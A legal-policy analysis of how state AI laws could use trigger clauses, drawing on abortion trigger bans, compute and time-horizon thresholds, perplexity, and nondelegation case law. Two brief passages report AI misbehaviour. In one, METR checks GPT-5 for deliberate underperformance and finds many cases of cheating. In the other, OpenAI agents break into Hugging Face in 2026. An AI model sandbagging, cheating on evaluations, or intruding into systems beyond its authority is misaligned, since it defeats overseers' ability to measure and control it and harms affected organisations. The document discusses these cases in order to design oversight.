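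Hope Medical Group for Women's *Verified Petition for Temporary Restraining Order and Preliminary and Permanent Injunction* (2022) describes three Louisiana bans with almost the same trigger. A 2006 ban on nearly all abortions appeared to carry up to two years in prison. A newer act added another ban on abortion at any stage, punishable by one to ten years in prison, and a ban on abortion from fifteen weeks, punishable by one to fifteen years. A doctor who performed an abortion at sixteen weeks could apparently face any of these penalties. The state also had a six-week ban with a different trigger and its own conditional repeal.

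No official was responsible for resolving this. On June 24 the attorney general announced on Twitter that the state's "trigger law" was in effect, without identifying which one, and his press release linked to the 2006 text without that month's amendments. Later that day he told reporters his office needed time to go through the laws. The health department told the clinic that the 2006 ban and "relevant provisions" of the new act were in effect, while the president of the New Orleans City Council questioned whether any ban was in effect. These accounts come from the plaintiffs, but their petition quotes the statements directly.

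A New Orleans judge blocked Louisiana's abortion bans on June 27. Raymond reported for Reuters that they took effect again on July 8, when another judge moved the case to Baton Rouge. Judge Donald Johnson of Baton Rouge then blocked them again. In his July 21 order, he wrote that medical students lacked "adequate notice if, or to what extent" they could continue to assist in abortions.

On July 29, the Louisiana Court of Appeal, First Circuit (2022) granted the state an appeal that suspended the injunction. A year later, the court reversed the injunction in its *Notice of Judgment and Disposition* (2023), because a court may not declare a statute unconstitutional at a preliminary hearing and the clinic had not shown that the bans were manifestly unconstitutional. The court did not decide whether the bans were too vague. The Louisiana case is therefore good evidence that overlapping triggers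 cause confusion and litigation, but not that they are unconstitutional.

### Naming the federal event

Drafters of the abortion trigger laws could name the obstacle they wanted removed, because *Roe* was a single decision. An AI drafter usually has to describe a federal law that does not exist yet. Naming a pending bill by its number is risky because Congress often moves the text of one bill into another. A better trigger describes what the federal law must require and of whom, for example that developers above a stated compute threshold must report serious safety incidents to a federal agency.

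The five federal events that an AI clause is most likely to use as triggers differ in how fully a public record can show whether the trigger has been met.

| Federal event | What a public record can prove | What may still need judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A statute becomes law | Its text, date of enactment and effective date | Whether its duties match the state's |
| An agency finalizes a rule | Its text, publication date and effective date | Whether it is strict enough to count |
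| The president issues an executive order | Its text and date | Whether it changes anyone's legal duties |
| A court issues a ruling | The opinion, the judgment and their dates | How much of the law the ruling covers |
| Congress has not acted by a set date | That the date has passed and which statutes exist | Whether a narrow or partial federal law counts as action |

If the trigger depends on a federal statute, "becomes law" is safer wording than "is signed by the president", because a bill can become law without a signature or over a veto. The drafter must also choose between the date of enactment and the date companies must comply. A trigger that ends state duties should normally use the compliance date, so that those duties do not end before the federal ones begin. A trigger that brings state duties into force can use the enactment date and add its own delay.

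An agency rule raises the same choice of dates, and it is also easier to undo, because the agency can postpone or rewrite it and a court can suspend it. A clause that ends a state duty when a federal rule takes effect should restart the duty if the rule stops applying, with enough notice for companies to resume their reports. The clause should also refer to a "final rule published in the Federal Register" rather than "federal standards", which could include a proposal or voluntary guidance.

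Executive orders make poor trigger events even though their text and dates are easy to check. Many only direct an agency to start work on a policy, and the agency may adopt a different one or none. In August 2026 the Supreme Court held that a challenge to one such order came too early, because it was speculative whether the Postal Service would issue the rule the order called for. A state that wants to respond to an order should normally wait for the resulting rule. The clearest exception is a trigger based on the president formally revoking a named order.

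If a court ruling triggers the law, the clause should name the court and the stage of the case that counts. The opinion gives the earliest date, while the formal judgment is more final but may come weeks later. If a lower court's ruling is enough, the clause should cover what happens when a higher court suspends or reverses it.

Under a 2026 Wyoming law, if a court blocks the ban on abortion after a heartbeat is detectable, a ban after viability takes effect instead. On May 1, 2026, the governor certified that a temporary restraining order had triggered this change. A state could similarly write an AI law so that a narrower disclosure duty takes effect if a court blocks its audit requirement. But temporary orders can end within weeks, so the law should specify when the backup duty stops.

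Federal inaction is the easiest trigger for companies to plan for because they know the date in advance. For example, state duties could begin on January 1, 2029, unless a federal statute then in force requires independent audits of frontier models. The drafter has to define what kind of federal statute would keep the duties from taking effect. "Unless Congress has regulated AI" would be too vague, since a law on AI-generated images might or might not count.

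### Deciding whether partial action counts

Several abortion clauses addressed partial federal action, but they set different thresholds. Arkansas allowed certification if the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in full or in part. North Dakota's clause covered a decision that gave the states back their authority "in whole or in part". South Dakota's required the Court to recognize authority to prohibit abortion "at all stages of pregnancy", as Cahn noted before the decision. If the Court had allowed states to ban abortion only after fifteen weeks, South Dakota's ban would not have taken effect, but officials elsewhere could have argued over whether theirs had. *Dobbs* removed the whole federal right, so this difference was never tested.

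A federal AI law is much more likely to cover only part of what a state regulates. If a state's clause turned off its whole act whenever Congress regulated "in whole or in part", a short federal reporting law could end the state's audits and whistleblower protections too. If the clause instead required federal law to match the whole act, the state might keep a duplicate reporting system for years because the federal law lacked one unrelated provision.

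Phrases such as "to the extent" let each part of a law follow the federal change, which seems to solve that problem but can leave readers to work out which parts are in force. This was one of the objections to Louisiana's wording, under which the law took effect "to the extent permitted". An AI statute can instead give each duty its own trigger. State incident reporting might end when federal incident reporting begins, and state audits when federal audits begin, while the other duties continue. The text would be longer, but a company could look up each duty separately.

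The drafter should also decide what happens to companies that the federal law leaves out. Suppose a federal reporting duty covers developers with revenue above $1 billion and the state's covers those above $500 million. A clause that ends the state duty "for any developer subject to the federal duty" would keep the state duty in place for developers with revenue between those two amounts.

### Automatic effect or certification

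Automatic effect works best when anyone can establish the event and its date from a public record, and when only one state law will change. South Dakota's clause came close to meeting these conditions in 2022. The weakness of automatic effect is that nobody has to announce the result, so officials may disagree about what the law now is, as they did in Louisiana. Immediate effect also leaves no time to adjust. The 19th reported that on the day of *Dobbs*, providers had to turn away patients who were already in their waiting rooms.

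Certification can be quick. Officials in Arkansas, Missouri, Oklahoma and Utah certified on the day of the decision. Mississippi's attorney general took three days, but also had to find it "reasonably probable" that a court would uphold the state's ban. Wyoming's governor took twenty-eight of the thirty days allowed. A certification clause settles who decides whether the trigger has been met, but that official can still be wrong, as in North Dakota, where the official certified too soon.

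An official might also refuse to certify. None of the seven states had that problem in 2022, but most certifications came quickly, which suggests that the officials wanted the bans to begin. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how a reluctant official would act. A governor elected on a promise to attract AI companies could leave an activating trigger unused for a full term. Missouri reduced this risk by accepting a declaration by the attorney general, a proclamation by the governor or a resolution of both houses. An AI law could do the same, provided it states that one valid certification is enough even if another official disagrees.

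The choice of certifier should depend on what is being certified. Utah used the legislature's lawyer, who is well placed to read a court opinion or confirm that a bill has become law. Deciding whether a federal audit rule is as strict as the state's requires technical knowledge, so an agency with AI specialists would be a better choice. The legislature should also list what the agency has to compare, such as the companies covered, the reporting deadline and the auditor's independence, because otherwise each new agency head could interpret "substantially equivalent" differently.

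Every certification duty needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the official misses it. For a yielding trigger, the duties imposed by the state law should continue until someone certifies that federal law has replaced them. For an activating trigger that depends only on a public record, those duties can begin on the statutory date even if the official fails to act. If the trigger is federal inaction, for example, the law could take effect on the chosen date unless the attorney general has certified that a qualifying federal statute is in force, so a reluctant official could not stop it by doing nothing.

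### Reviewing the certification and publishing the date

A written certification gives a court something specific to review. In North Dakota, Romanick ruled on July 27 that the attorney general had misread the clause. He did not have to decide whether the ban was constitutional, and the attorney general could correct the mistake the same afternoon. Louisiana had no certification to challenge, so the clinic had to attack the bans themselves. Johnson agreed that the bans were vague, but the appeal court reversed his injunction more than a year after the suit began, without deciding whether they were.

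An AI law should name the court that can review a certification and give affected companies and residents a short period, perhaps thirty days, to challenge it. Residents need this right under a yielding trigger because a company is unlikely to sue when an official wrongly ends its duties. The law should also allow a challenge when an official misses the deadline. If the duties begin only after the review period, a court has a chance to correct an error before anyone has to comply. North Dakota's thirty-day delay provided that chance, whereas Utah's ban had already taken effect when a judge blocked it.

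The law also has to specify whether a court challenge delays the duties. An automatic pause would let any company postpone an AI law by filing a weak case, so it would be better to keep the published date unless a judge orders otherwise. The law should also specify whether a corrected certification restarts the full delay or only adds the days lost.

The certifier should publish the starting date, the evidence for it, and a list of the sections affected. Mississippi's ten days ran from the publication of the attorney general's determination, so anyone who saw it could calculate when the ban would begin. Texas announced the exact date twenty-nine days ahead. An AI agency should post at least this much on its website, with a link to the current text of the law, and send the notice directly to developers that already file reports with the state.

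## Writing a trigger based on AI capability

A trigger based on AI capability is harder to write than one based on a federal statute, which has a text and a date. No official notice announces that an AI model has become able to carry out a cyberattack without help, so a drafter who wants state duties to begin at that point has to choose a measurable proxy for that ability. California and the European Union both chose training compute, which is easy to administer but has become a less reliable indicator of what models can do. Capability tests are closer to what a legislature cares about, but their results depend on who runs them, and companies control access to the models.

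The table compares seven possible measures. The last, perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI proposed it in November 2026 as a basis for limits on AI development.

| Measure | Can outsiders verify it? | Known before training? | How a company could game it | What makes it outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly, from chips, power and spending | Yes | Copy a larger model's abilities into a smaller one | Better algorithms |
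| Benchmark scores | Yes, for released models | No | Train on the test questions | Models reach the top score |
| Time horizon | Yes, with access to the model | Only as a forecast | Keep the strongest model private | Models outgrow the longest tasks |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Only with the company's help | No | Test with little effort | New tools and methods of attack |
| Actual incidents | Sometimes | No | Fail to report them | Little, but the harm comes first |
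| Developer's own threshold | Rarely | The company sets it | Rewrite it | The company may not update it |
| Perplexity | Not at present | Roughly | Choose a favorable test text | Gains from later training |

### Training compute

A company knows early whether it will cross a compute threshold, because it has to reserve chips and power before it trains a large model. The EU AI Act relies on this. It requires a company to notify the EU within two weeks of crossing the act's threshold or learning that it will, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains. A high threshold also spares small companies. The same paper cites an estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, costs about $100 million.

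The EU's figure, 10^25, is a tenth of California's and, unlike California's, creates a presumption that a model above it poses systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model on other evidence and amend the figure as algorithms and hardware improve, whereas only the Legislature can change California's. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about twenty models above 10^25 and none known to be above 10^26.

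Both figures are based on the assumption that more training compute produces a more capable model. That is broadly true at any one time, but better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If they halved it each year, then two years from now a model could match today's 10^26-operation model with only 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and California's law would not cover it.

Companies also make models more capable after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that companies were turning to "reasoning" models, which do more computation while answering a question, and that laws based on the size of the pretraining run would miss the resulting gains. OpenAI's own figures support the warning. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4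 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar pretraining scores, so nearly all the improvement between them came from later stages. Caputo also suggested that gains from pretraining might be running out, but this now looks premature because OpenAI's scores began improving again with GPT-5.3.

### Loopholes in compute thresholds

Pistillo and Villalobos examined four techniques that could let a company build a more capable model without crossing the thresholds in the EU AI Act or a 2023 US executive order, which has since been revoked. Newer state laws have closed some of these gaps.

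One technique is fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller, selected set of data. The executive order did not specify whether the compute used for fine-tuning counted. The EU act counts it, and SB 53 adds the compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total. Pistillo and Villalobos thought counting all of it would be impractical, because one website alone hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They proposed counting fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15 percent of the original training compute.

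They derived that figure from a published scaling law in which a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Measurements of the error vary by about 1 percent, so they required a 2 percent fall to conclude that a model had really improved. That fall requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times the original compute, which they rounded up to a 15 percent increase.

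The 15 percent rule still leaves a gap near the threshold. A company could train a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and fine-tune it with another 10^25. The total would exceed 10^26, but the fine-tuning would not count because it is under 11 percent of the original. One method noted in the paper also greatly improved some models with 1 percent extra compute or less. California's approach of counting all compute is safer for a company's own models. But a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's very large model could have the original compute counted toward its own total, so a drafter should consider setting a minimum amount of added compute for that case.

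Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a new "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability with far less compute. In the examples in Pistillo and Villalobos, the reduction ranges from 2.5 times to 50 times. They suggest that regulators multiply a student's training compute by up to ten, so that 2 × 10^25 operations could count as 2 × 10^26. One multiplier cannot fit reductions that vary so much, and a regulator would first have to know that the developer had used a teacher. A state could instead require developers to disclose distillation from any model above the compute threshold, and it could apply a lower threshold to the student.

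A company can also enlarge an existing model and continue training it. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, this saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train a model from scratch, and they would add the saved compute to the model's total. If the saving were 50 percent, an expanded model that used 6 × 10^25 operations would count as 1.2 × 10^26.

The fourth technique moves computation from training to inference, when someone uses the model. The paper estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of computation on each answer can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. It recommends that thresholds account for inference, but this is difficult to write into a statute because a company fixes the training total once, while its customers decide afterward how long the model works on each problem. A legislature could refer to the highest inference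 setting that the developer uses or sells, but it would then be simpler to test what the model can do at that setting.

### Benchmarks, danger tests and incidents

California once considered measuring AI capability directly. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, the AI bill that the governor later vetoed, covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by "benchmarks commonly used" for leading models. Pistillo and Villalobos record that the final bill replaced this test with fixed thresholds for compute and cost. The draft's advantage was that better algorithms would not have weakened a standard tied to 2024 performance. But it did not name the benchmarks, so two companies could have chosen different ones and reached opposite conclusions about whether a model was covered.

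Naming a benchmark creates other problems. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in training data, and a model trained on them will score too well. A benchmark also stops distinguishing between models when they all score near the top. Even before that, scores are better for ranking models than for measuring how much more dangerous one is than another. An increase from 70 to 80 percent might reflect a small gain in reliability or a new ability.

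A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can carry out a harmful task, such as breaking into a realistic computer network. It is the closest match to what a legislature wants to know, but a company can run it only after training has produced a model, and a low score may reflect a poor test rather than a lack of capability. Evaluators have to choose which tools the model gets, how many attempts it can make and how much computation it can use. A company that wants to stay below a threshold could restrict all three to lower the model's score.

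A model can also distort its own test results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how the nonprofit, which tests AI models, checked whether OpenAI's GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. METR thought this unlikely after another AI system reviewed the model's reasoning, but the review also found many cases of cheating. To be confident that the results were not misleading, METR relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. A statute that uses such tests should require the company to answer the evaluator's checklist, with penalties for false answers.

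A state could still use a compute threshold to decide which developers must pay for evaluation, and impose heavier duties only on those whose models show the dangerous ability. This would spare small companies the cost of testing, but it would miss a dangerous model trained below the threshold.

An incident is the most convincing evidence of a capability, but it comes after the harm. Outsiders can sometimes confirm an incident. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR later investigated the agents' behavior. An incident inside one company's systems is much easier to hide, and companies have an incentive not to report it if a report triggers new duties. A drafter can weaken that incentive by applying the duties to every large developer, even those that had no incident, and by accepting evidence from victims or employees.

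### A worked example: the 160-hour trigger

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

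*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 20 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose a state law requires independent audits once any model's time horizon reaches 160 hours, or four weeks of full-time human work. Going from 27 to 160 hours takes log₂(160 ÷ 27), or about 2.6, doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is just over nine months.

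| Doubling time | Months from November 20, 2026 | Approximate date at 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.7 | Mid-July 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 9.2 | Late August 2027 |
| 6 months | 15.4 | Early March 2028 |

All three dates fall between the Texas legislature's 2027 regular session, which ends on May 31, and the next one, which begins in January 2029. By then, models would have passed 500 hours even at the slowest doubling time in the table. If Texas wanted the audits to begin near 160 hours, it would have to pass the law before the 2027 session ends or rely on the governor to call a special session.

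California's legislature meets every year, but its session is nearly over by late August. If lawmakers waited until the threshold was crossed and passed a bill in 2028, the law would ordinarily take effect on January 1, 2029, about sixteen months after the crossing. At 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon would have grown more than twentyfold by then. A trigger clause passed in 2027 would avoid that delay. The case for a trigger is stronger here than it was for permanent daylight saving time, because AI keeps changing while the legislature is out of session.

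The delay between the trigger event and the start of duties matters for the same reason. If duties begin ninety days after the trigger event, the horizon will have grown from 160 to about 280 hours by the time anyone has to comply. A legislature that wants duties in force at 160 hours should set the trigger at about 90 hours.

These dates assume that the trend continues, and recent forecasts have not held up well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January 14, 2026, guess that the best model would have a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. By March 5 she thought her software forecasts were much too low, because a new model had raised the longest horizon from about five hours to about twelve. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, but it comes from a newer, harder set of tasks, so the two are not directly comparable. The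 main advantage of a trigger tied to the measurement itself, rather than to a fixed date, is that it does not depend on a forecast being right.

### METR's warnings about measurement

The measurement is much less exact than a number in a statute suggests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its previous set of tasks. Cotra, who now works at METR, gives the 95 percent confidence interval for the twelve-hour model as 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks are scarce, and for many of them METR has estimated the human time instead of measuring it. The November update added longer tasks, but 160 hours is about six times its highest reading, so a trigger at that level may need tasks that nobody has built yet.

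Other researchers have found the level of the horizon less certain than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an evaluator whose human times differed from METR's by that factor would declare the 160-hour threshold crossed more than four months earlier or later than METR would.

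The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rises more steadily outside that range, which is somewhat reassuring for a threshold at 160 hours.

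A long horizon also does not mean that a model can work alone for that long, as METR explains, though many legislators would assume it does. METR's tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. A 160-hour trigger would therefore suit a law about automated hacking or AI research better than one about AI replacing lawyers.

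The 50 percent success rate also needs thought. A hacker who can try again after each failure may need only one success in twenty, so a drafter concerned with misuse may want a lower hour figure. A company that wants to hand a job over to AI needs near certainty. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, but says that measuring a 99 percent horizon accurately would take many more tasks.

An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not promise to test every notable model. In March 2026, it corrected a calculation error that had affected published figures. A state clause that refers to METR's results should specify the version of the test, whether a later correction can undo a trigger, and who measures the horizon if METR stops publishing. Whether a private evaluator's result may activate a trigger at all is a nondelegation question, discussed below.

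The clause also has to specify whether unreleased models count. METR's regular figures cover public models, but companies often use stronger ones internally. A threshold limited to public models would not cover the period when a company is using its best system to do its own research.

### The dispute over perplexity

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment, or token. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, if the loss uses natural logarithms. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

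*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use this perplexity score to compare models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a model's intelligence comes mainly from pretraining and that later methods mostly harness it. Unlike compute, perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms, because a more efficient method produces a lower loss from the same number of operations. Perplexity also stays usable if AI systems take over much of the research.

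OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal computer code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematics problems when it fell to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, according to a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). He proposes that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

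The proposal is structured like a trigger clause, but Pachocki's admission about the next range of scores makes it hard to attach legal duties to a number. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A legislature could say that a loss of 0.70 is lower than anything seen before, but it could not explain why audits should begin there rather than at 0.72.

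Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve, and called loss an excellent research tool. But he objected that a limit based on loss would be easy to game, and that loss misses much of what makes models capable because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The clearest example from his post, given in the Rupture Brief, is that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

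Kaplan also warned that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. A state trigger would be less likely to cause this, since it would only add duties such as audits. But if the duties were expensive, a company could keep its pretraining score just above the threshold and improve the model in other ways.

Ivanov's small study, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that, among reasoning models whose developers publish the underlying files, models with the same perplexity still improved about 52 percent as fast as the best such models overall. Ivanov doubts that the figure would hold for the leading private models, especially under a cap. If it did, the capability of models at a given perplexity threshold would still rise over time, as it would at a compute threshold, but more slowly.

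Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies. Each company measures its loss on its own private code, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. A state could correct for the difference in tokens by measuring loss per character. But every company would also have to run its models on the same text, and someone outside the companies would have to keep that text secret, because a published text would soon end up in training data. Until such a test exists, a state can reasonably ask developers to report perplexity but should not make duties depend on it.

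### A threshold judged by the company: Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's experience in 2026 is the best evidence so far of what happens when a company nears a capability threshold of its own, like those SB 53 requires. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as voluntary, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), one way to meet this threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in one year, with automation plausibly causing a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

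Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR reviewed that section with access to the unredacted report and concluded that the public version had understated the acceleration. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

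In a broader study published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Five days later, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document it had filed with regulators before selling shares to the public. In the amendment, the company said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models.

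Anthropic had good reason to include expectations in the test. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, so a threshold based on past results would be met late. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models the company had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

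A clause also needs a rule for uncertainty. If a statute set the threshold at a factor of 2 and used METR's best estimate, Anthropic would be right at the line. The law would not apply if METR's whole range had to be above 2, but it would have applied some time ago if any part of the range were enough. The best estimate is a reasonable standard for a duty to disclose or allow an audit, but a legislature might want stronger evidence before it allowed an agency to stop a model's release.

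Anthropic gave METR unusual access and then declared the threshold met when it could have kept arguing that the evidence was unclear, so the case does not show a company concealing that it had crossed a threshold. It made the declaration in a securities filing, where a misleading statement can bring legal liability, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. A state could create a similar incentive by requiring a signed declaration to a named agency within a fixed number of days, with the unredacted evidence attached and a penalty for false statements.

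A state would also need to control changes to the threshold, since SB 53 lets a company raise its threshold just before a model reaches it. Anthropic lists new versions of its policy that took effect in April, May and July 2026. A statute could apply the threshold that was in force when the company began training the model.

Outside evaluators could check the company's judgment, but they now need its consent to get access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to host evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff. A state law could require large developers to provide such access and let the evaluators send redacted material to the state agency in confidence. The agency could then decide whether the threshold had been met without publishing anything that would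 help a competitor.

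## Keeping the decision with the legislature: nondelegation challenges

A state legislature can usually pass a complete law that takes effect only after an outside event, such as an act of Congress. It takes a greater legal risk if it agrees in advance to follow rules that another government has not yet written. The risk is greater still if a private organization's decision puts the law into effect. Challengers attack all three arrangements under the nondelegation doctrine, but courts treat them differently.

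### The federal cases

Lawyers use the term "contingent legislation" for a law that depends on a future fact. The US Supreme Court first upheld such a law in *The Brig Aurora* (1813). Congress had let a ban on trade with Britain and France expire, then provided that it would revive against one country if the president proclaimed that the other had stopped interfering with American shipping. PastPaperHero's case summary, *Cargo of the Brig Aurora v. United States*, explains that Congress could do this because it had set the rule itself and the president only announced a fact.

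In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court said that Congress cannot delegate its legislative power to the president, but upheld a tariff law that left him a good deal of judgment. Some goods entered the country free until he found that the exporting country was charging unequal and unreasonable duties on American products, at which point tariffs fixed by Congress applied. According to Lexplug's *Field v. Clark*, the majority saw the president as an agent of Congress who ascertained a fact, while Justice Lamar dissented. People can disagree about whether a duty is unreasonable, so the case helps a state that wants an official to assess an AI model's abilities rather than just look up a date.

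The modern federal test comes from *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928). As Postell and May explain in *The Myth of the State Nondelegation Doctrines* (2022), Congress may leave a decision to someone else if its statute gives that person an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is lenient, and when the Supreme Court heard another major case in 2025, it had not struck down a federal law for violating nondelegation since 1935.

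That case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. Telecommunications companies pay into it at a rate that the Federal Communications Commission sets with help from a private company. A lower court had found that Congress's delegation to the commission and the commission's reliance on the company were unconstitutional in combination, even if each was lawful alone. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three. The statute let the commission collect only what was "sufficient" for the subsidy programs, according to Weil's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation Challenge* (2025). SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* adds that the company gave only non-binding advice and the commission made every decision.

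These cases bind Congress, not the states. State judges apply their own constitutions, but they often cite the federal cases. Federal courts have also drawn on state law, as *Hampton* did, according to Silver (2022) in *Nondelegation in the States*. Postell and May cite a count of thirty-five states whose constitutions expressly separate the branches of government, but they find that this wording rarely settles a case because judges still have to decide whether the power in dispute is legislative.

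### Can a law wait for an event?

The Washington Supreme Court's opinion in *Diversified Investment Partnership v. DSHS* (1989) contains an unusually clear defense of trigger clauses. Under Washington law, some nursing homes received higher Medicaid payments after a change of owner. A clause in that law made any part of it "inoperative" if a federal agency found that the part conflicted with the conditions for federal money. Congress tightened those conditions in July 1984, federal officials objected to the state's payments in June 1985, and the higher payments lapsed. An investor that had bought a nursing home in September 1984 argued that the clause let federal officials suspend a state law.

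The court disagreed because the legislature had already decided that the payments were worth having only while they did not endanger federal funding. It had not delegated that judgment, even though federal officials controlled the triggering event. The court applied the same reasoning to laws that have not yet begun and laws due to lapse, so the reasoning protects both activating and yielding triggers. The court also listed decisions from other states upholding laws that depended on federal spending, on the president ending a federal conservation act, or on legislation in other states. The decisions about legislation in other states are helpful to anyone drafting a reciprocal clause.

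The Washington clause let the state agency write interim rules to resolve the conflict. As a safeguard, the agency had to report those rules to the legislature at its next session, with recommendations. Lawmakers then amended the statute themselves in 1986. An AI law with a yielding trigger could likewise require the certifying agency to report within a year on which state duties had ended and whether the federal replacement was working.

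Kitchen (2013), in *Negative Lawmaking Delegations*, is more suspicious of laws that let an executive official switch off statutory text. He argues that this can undo the compromise that got a bill passed, and he relies on the US Supreme Court's 1998 decision against the president's line-item veto. His argument is about the federal constitution, and he acknowledges that lower courts have not extended the 1998 decision in this way. But the political point applies to states too. Suppose some legislators accepted a weak reporting duty only because the same bill required audits. If an official could later end the audits at will, those legislators could lose what they bargained for. A clause that lets an official end the audits should therefore list the conditions for doing so and give the official no choice once they are met.

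A trigger that looks like a request for approval is riskier. Silver describes a 1922 Maryland decision, still good law, against an act that would have taken effect only if the state's voters approved it. Maryland's highest court later upheld a statute that depended on voters ratifying a constitutional amendment, because nobody had asked them to approve the statute itself. The distinction is thin, since the voters controlled the outcome both times. A clause that puts an act into effect if the US Department of Commerce approves it would still be a poor choice in any state. A drafter can avoid this problem by choosing an event that would happen for reasons unrelated to the act, such as Congress passing an AI law.

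### Kentucky's section 60

With some exceptions, section 60 of Kentucky's constitution prohibits laws that take effect on the approval of any authority other than the General Assembly, the state's legislature. Abortion providers relied on it in June 2022 when they challenged Kentucky's trigger ban, which the legislature had passed in 2019. They argued that the ban had taken effect on the authority of the US Supreme Court and that the legislature had delegated its power to define crimes. On July 22, Judge Mitch Perry blocked the ban, partly because he considered it an unlawful delegation, but an appeal court lifted his order ten days later.

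In *Cameron v. EMW Women's Surgical Center* (2023), the Supreme Court of Kentucky left the ban in force without deciding either claim. It held that the providers could pursue both claims, because winning might invalidate the statute, and sent them back to the trial court. But it agreed that Perry should not have blocked the ban in the meantime. He had relied on harm to patients, whose rights the providers could not assert, and the providers' own loss of business was not irreparable harm. In Kentucky, an AI developer that complained only about the cost of an audit might eventually win, but for the same reason it would probably have to pay for the audit first.

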